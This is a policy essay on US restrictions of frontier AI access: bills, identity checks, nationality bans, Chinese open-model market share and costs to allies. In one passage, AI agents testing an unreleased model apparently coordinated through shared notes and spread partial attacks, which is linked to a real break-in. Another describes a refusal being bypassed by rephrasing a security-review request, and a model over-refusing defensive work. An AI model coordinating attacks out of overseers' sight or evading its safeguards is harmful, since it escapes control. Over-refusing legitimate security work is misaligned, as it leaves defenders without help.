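In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could make identity checks more credible by trying to get round them. If they can buy a Claude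 account through a reseller in a blocked country within an hour, the provider's policy on that country does little to block access.

Congress has three more ambitious proposals before it. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ in how a model would reach its users:

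| Proposal | Before release | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, with no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval, with independent organisations doing the evaluation | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model before internal or external use | Block a model that looks unacceptably dangerous, and order emergency halts |

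All three mainly address whether anyone may have a model, not which customers may. The July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A regulator that can refuse a release could presumably also approve it on condition that the developer vets certain users. Congress should make that option explicit, because otherwise officials may have to choose between blocking a useful model and allowing the general release of one that needs a narrower audience.

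SAFE AI would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would encourage them to contain a model that breaks into another company's systems on its own. It might give them less reason to check customers, since a hacker who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the attack.

Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would largely put the administration's current practice into law. That would be an improvement if it came with published criteria and a way to appeal. SAFE AI is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, and several generations of models could reach the public by then.

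### Keeping the strongest models internal

The simplest way for a company to stop customers from misusing a model is to keep the model internal. In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

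Anthropic is right about this, as OpenAI's experience shows. OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks. The agents began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. Over time the notes became a kind of message board where agents shared partial attacks and handed over unfinished work, according to Nolan's summary of an account of the researchers' talk. No customer was involved, so an identity check could not have helped.

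Keeping a model internal leaves other risks. A spy can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, and the company may run it with more computing power and fewer safeguards than it would for a customer. The White House framework apparently limits employees' access during the 30-day review, but a developer that never plans to release a model might have no reason to submit it. SAFE AI's requirement to test models before internal use would close that gap.

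Holding back a model still makes sense when the developer can't yet control it, or when it would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. During the delay, the developer should fix the security flaws the model finds and let outsiders examine the model, because otherwise only the developer has evidence about it.

### Whether these tools need a rule on foreigners

Checking nationality is a poor way to identify hostile accounts. Suppose that foreigners hold 60% of the provider's one million accounts and 80% of the 1,000 hostile ones. A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would remove 800 hostile accounts and 599,200 innocent ones, or 749 innocent accounts for each hostile one. The check described earlier caught more of the hostile accounts and flagged a sixtieth as many innocent ones. These percentages are invented, but no plausible change to them would make nationality a good test.

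A rule for foreigners also requires checking Americans, because the provider has to ask everyone for documents to find out who is foreign. This is why Anthropic switched off its models for all users in June. The 2024 cloud proposal had the same problem. Once a provider has verified its customers, it can use that information against false accounts and returning criminals from any country.

Most of the instruments in this section therefore work better when they apply to everyone. Classifiers, limits on linked accounts and tests before release don't depend on a user's citizenship. Neither does vetted access. It is stricter than a ban on foreigners where strictness matters most, because it also requires American criminals to explain why they need a model that can write attacks.

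These universal checks work poorly against a capable organisation that behaves well until its government tells it not to. A Chinese security company may have real customers, a clean record and a good reason to want GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion still applies to that company, and a provider can't tell from its past conduct what its government will ask of it next year. This is a good reason to restrict access to the strongest hacking tools based on a company's ownership, but a weak one for refusing the same company help with routine work such as invoicing.

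Banks handle a similar problem by identifying every customer and refusing those on a sanctions list. The government could give AI providers a similar list of military-intelligence bodies, their contractors and known resellers of false accounts. The government often has intelligence about them that providers lack. Front companies would escape the list for a while, as they do in banking, so providers would still have to watch for suspicious use. But a provider can act quickly on a name, as Anthropic apparently did when officials asked it to cut off a telecommunications company. Other customers in that company's country can keep their accounts.

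## What restricting foreign access costs the United States

A blacklist of military bodies and their front companies would affect almost no foreign customers, while a ban by nationality, like the June order, would affect many more. Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends on what the United States gives up (premise 5). Critics expect it to lose customers, the trust of its allies, foreign researchers, and the ability to see what hostile users do with AI. The last two losses follow fairly directly from how such a ban works, but the loss of customers is so far mostly a forecast.

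### Where the customers are going

Critics most often quote figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through one API. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that American restrictions may have sped this up by forcing China to develop cheap models and release them openly.

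Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2% of global usage in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens on its platform in the week of November 23. Seven Chinese developers account for 83% of the platform's open-weight usage, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

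A share "among the top models" can mislead because it excludes the use of lower-ranked models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* lists six Chinese and three American models in the top nine for the week ending November 22. The six Chinese models had 85% of the top nine's tokens but 53% of all tokens on OpenRouter.

Token counts also exaggerate the importance of cheap models. An AI agent rereads its instructions and files at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Agents accounted for 79% of November's tokens but only 21% of requests, and developers have good reason to run this work on the cheapest model that can do it. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, so customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open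 ones.

OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own servers, and consumer apps. American developers do a lot of their business through these channels. For example, about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

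Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives download figures from Hugging Face, with the caution that a download is not a sale or a working product. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, summarises Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which includes a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it stands to gain from good news about closed models.

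| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to November 22 | 53% for the six most used Chinese models |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Just over 25% for all open-weight models |
| Downloads from Hugging Face over a year | 41% for Chinese models |
| Tokens used by American companies, September | 19% for all open-weight models |
| Spending on models by American companies, September | 4% for all open-weight models, 3.6% for Chinese ones |

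Chinese models' share therefore ranges from about 4% to more than half, depending on whether one counts money or tokens, and on whose spending or usage is counted. American AI companies still earn most of the money. But open models' share of the tokens American companies use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because their prices dropped so fast. Revenue may therefore be a late sign that customers are leaving.

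### Price and the June order

Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter months before the June order. They passed 30% of traffic in the week of February 8 and stayed above it, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. By November 22 they had led the weekly count for 30 straight weeks, so the streak began in late April, about six weeks before the order.

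Many users of Chinese open models are also American. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, quoted by Dataconomy, says these models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". American companies had little reason to fear a ban on foreigners, although the June order cut them off for a while. Their main reason for switching seems to be price. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charges $5.00 for GPT-5.5. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that Lindy, an American start-up, was spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll. Its chief executive says Lindy moved all its work to DeepSeek because it was "10x cheaper".

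Graylin and Rosenwasser could reply that American policy caused those low prices, since Chinese developers short of chips had to learn to be efficient. They may be partly right, but controls on models barely existed before June, so this argument counts only against chip controls.

Card payments suggest that the shutdown did Anthropic little harm at home. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 43.5% of American customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid Anthropic in July, the month after the order, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The share reached 44.8% by October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). These figures exclude foreign customers, who had more to fear.

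The direct loss of sales from a ban like June's is also small. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad, and Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic models in the summer. If foreign customers spent the same share on Fable 5, permanently banning those sales would cost Anthropic at most 3.8% of its annual revenue, and an 18-day ban would cost about 0.2%. Many of those customers would use a weaker Claude model instead, so the loss would be smaller.

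Fear of another ban could cost more. If it led a tenth of Anthropic's foreign customers to drop all its models, the company would lose about 3.3% of its revenue, nearly as much as it would lose from a permanent foreign ban on Fable 5. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together earn $122.7 billion a year from businesses using AI. If a third of that also comes from abroad, losing a tenth of the foreign revenue would cost them about $4 billion a year.

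### Reactions abroad

Foreign developers quickly advertised alternatives to American models. On June 13, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

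Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the Chinese, Brazilian and Japanese releases as responses to Washington. That is plausible for the advertising, but the models themselves could not have been built in a day or two. They also mention Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, but both projects had already chosen to use Qwen by the end of 2025. All five examples show that buyers have alternatives, but none shows a customer leaving an American company because of the order.

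Europe's reaction matters more, because European governments are large customers and can write rules. When the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen presented a package of technology laws in June, she said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). A proposed law in the package would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, based partly on how free they are from foreign control. Government bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work, so American providers could lose some of that business.

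The Commission began preparing that law well before Anthropic released Fable 5, and Europe had older reasons to worry. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his email account, which Microsoft hosted. The June order strengthened the case for a policy that Europe already wanted.

Allies' requests are perhaps the best evidence of how they reacted. G7 leaders reportedly discussed a channel for "trusted partners" that would restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. Chavez concludes that they wanted access to American AI rather than independence from it. That seems right for now. However, allies that ask for guaranteed access are no longer sure they can rely on it, and CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, expects allied governments to remember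 the episode.

Evidence from Canada is thinner. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, published a sponsored post reporting that the Canadian government, like Europe, wants more independence in technology. In August, Thomson Reuters, which is based in Toronto, moved some document review from Claude to a model it had developed from Qwen. But its technology chief attributed the change to cost and the value of a specialised model, and did not mention the order.

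Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the June restrictions among events that could damage its reputation with customers, partners and employees. But companies list possible dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this passage reports no actual loss. The warning about "material revenue losses" refers to an earlier dispute, in which the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

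Six months may be too short to see much of an effect, since companies sign contracts for a year or more and governments buy slowly. A good test would compare foreign and American customers. Both saw the same price cuts, so if foreigners left Anthropic faster than Americans after June 12, most of the difference would come from lost trust. Anthropic and OpenRouter both know where their customers pay from, so either could make the comparison.

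### Selling models as a security policy

The US government has its own reasons to want American AI sold abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and applications together to friendly countries to keep them from turning to China. An executive order the same month set up the American AI Exports Program, which gives groups of companies diplomatic and financial help to offer these packages abroad. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. These policies were compatible while the government withheld chips from rivals and supported model sales to friendly countries. The June order conflicted with the export policy because it withheld models from friendly countries too.

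R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, contrasts the order with the plan's promise to free AI companies from "bureaucratic red tape". The bigger conflict is over reliability, because a ministry choosing a model for its tax office can tolerate American paperwork but not a sudden loss of access to the model.

Exports can serve US security. Foreign customers help pay for the next American training run, and their money does not go to a Chinese competitor. A government that depends on American models also has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Just Security argues that the country whose models everyone else builds on will have lasting influence over standards and security, and notes that developers have already made more than 200,000 models from Qwen.

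That last argument probably overstates what China gains. A company that has downloaded Qwen can change it and keep using it even if Alibaba or Beijing objects, whereas an API customer loses access if the provider cuts it off. American sales therefore make each customer more dependent than Chinese downloads do. But the United States can use that dependence as leverage only a few times, because each cutoff encourages other customers to find a second supplier.

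### What a nationality rule does inside a laboratory

More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. Like their figure for foreign-born staff, this one overstates how many people a ban would affect, because it includes citizens and permanent residents.

Barring even a modest share of staff would disrupt research, because researchers work in teams. Suppose that 70% of a company's technical staff are foreign-born and half of those are citizens or permanent residents. The ban would then apply to 35% of staff. If they were spread across teams at random, about 88% of five-person teams would include at least one of them. Those teams would have to divide their code, test results and meetings between people who may use the model and people who may not. If the ban applied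 to only 20% of staff, it would still affect two-thirds of teams.

Permanent residence is also a poor measure of loyalty. Engineers born in India or China can wait many years for it because the United States limits how many people from each country can get it each year. The ban could therefore exclude someone who has worked at the company for eight years and admit a new employee who married an American.

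So far the damage seems slight. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models for about two weeks before Lutnick exempted them, and BIS had exempted permanent foreign employees from its 2025 control on model weights. Any future rule could include a similar exemption, so this is the easiest of the four harms to avoid. But an employer can't promise an exemption that depends on the commerce secretary, and a researcher may consider that when choosing between offers in San Francisco and London.

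### Attackers out of sight and defenders shut out

If a ban moves hostile users from Claude to a downloaded copy of Kimi, Anthropic can no longer watch them or close their accounts. The public also learns less about AI-assisted hacking, since most of what it knows comes from Anthropic and OpenAI watching their own customers.

Suppose that monitoring prevents a share *d* of the harm that hostile users would otherwise do with an American model, and that an open model would let them do *u* times as much harm as the American one without monitoring. A ban that drives all of them to the open model reduces harm only if

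*u* < 1 − *d*.

If attackers would do 100 units of harm with an unmonitored American model, and monitoring prevents 40% of it, they do 60. If the ban moves them to an open model that is 70% as useful to them, harm rises to 70. If the open model is only 40% as useful, harm falls to 40. Nobody knows what share of the harm monitoring prevents, but open models become more useful to attackers as they catch up, so the argument for keeping attackers on monitored models gets stronger over time.

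Two things weaken the argument that restricting foreign access makes misuse harder to detect. First, the most skilled attackers may already avoid American APIs because they know the providers are watching. Second, some people use open models through hosting companies, which could also watch for misuse. OpenRouter lists 131 companies that run models for customers. A careful attacker, though, would rent servers and run the model himself.

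Monitoring foreign users also erodes their trust. Chavez explains that American law can force a provider to hand over data it holds abroad and to help with secret surveillance of foreigners. Foreign use of American models could therefore give Washington intelligence, which is one of the main reasons European governments want alternatives. The United States can't promote its ability to monitor foreign users as a security benefit and expect those users to be comfortable with it.

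Bans also exclude people abroad who protect American systems, such as programmers in Germany or India who maintain software used by American hospitals and banks. According to CEPA, in the test behind the June order, researchers gave Fable 5 code with known and planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security expert, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Although Anthropic had chosen her to assess the research, her point is hard to dispute because defenders routinely ask models to fix code.

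### Replies from supporters of controls

Most of these costs come from the breadth of the June order, so they count less against narrower controls. A rule against sales to China would cost little, because Anthropic already refuses customers there and companies under majority Chinese ownership. For the same reason, the rule would achieve less than it seems to, and would mainly be useful against resellers and less careful providers.

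A vague rule could still be expensive. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future restrictions might cover "China-linked" customers. That phrase could include a Singapore software company with one Chinese investor. The government would do better to set an ownership threshold or name the organisations it means.

Exempting allies would answer the complaints from Europe and Japan but leave out countries between allies and adversaries, such as India and Brazil, as the 2025 control on model weights did. Chinese developers would be glad to supply those markets. The United States would also still need to vet organisations in allied countries, as officials' suspicions about a South Korean telecommunications company showed. Barring a small number of organisations, wherever they are, would offend fewer governments than exempting a few favoured countries.

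Narrow rules can also damage trust if the target is badly chosen. The sanction on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor named one man, and Europeans still cite it as proof that American technology is unsafe to depend on. Chavez therefore wants the United States to commit in advance to cutting off an ally only for stated reasons, such as stealing model weights or passing technology to banned users, and normally only after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Hospitals and other essential services would keep running throughout. Washington could write these terms into deals under the exports programme, and later into law.

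Allies might doubt a promise that the next president could withdraw, but the United States has made a stronger kind before. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. It could hardly give up all power to withdraw a dangerous AI model. But promising to publish its reasons for any withdrawal and to protect hospitals' access would limit that power little except in an emergency. Those promises would also give a foreign ministry a reason to cite for choosing an American model when a Chinese supplier offers one that nobody can switch off.
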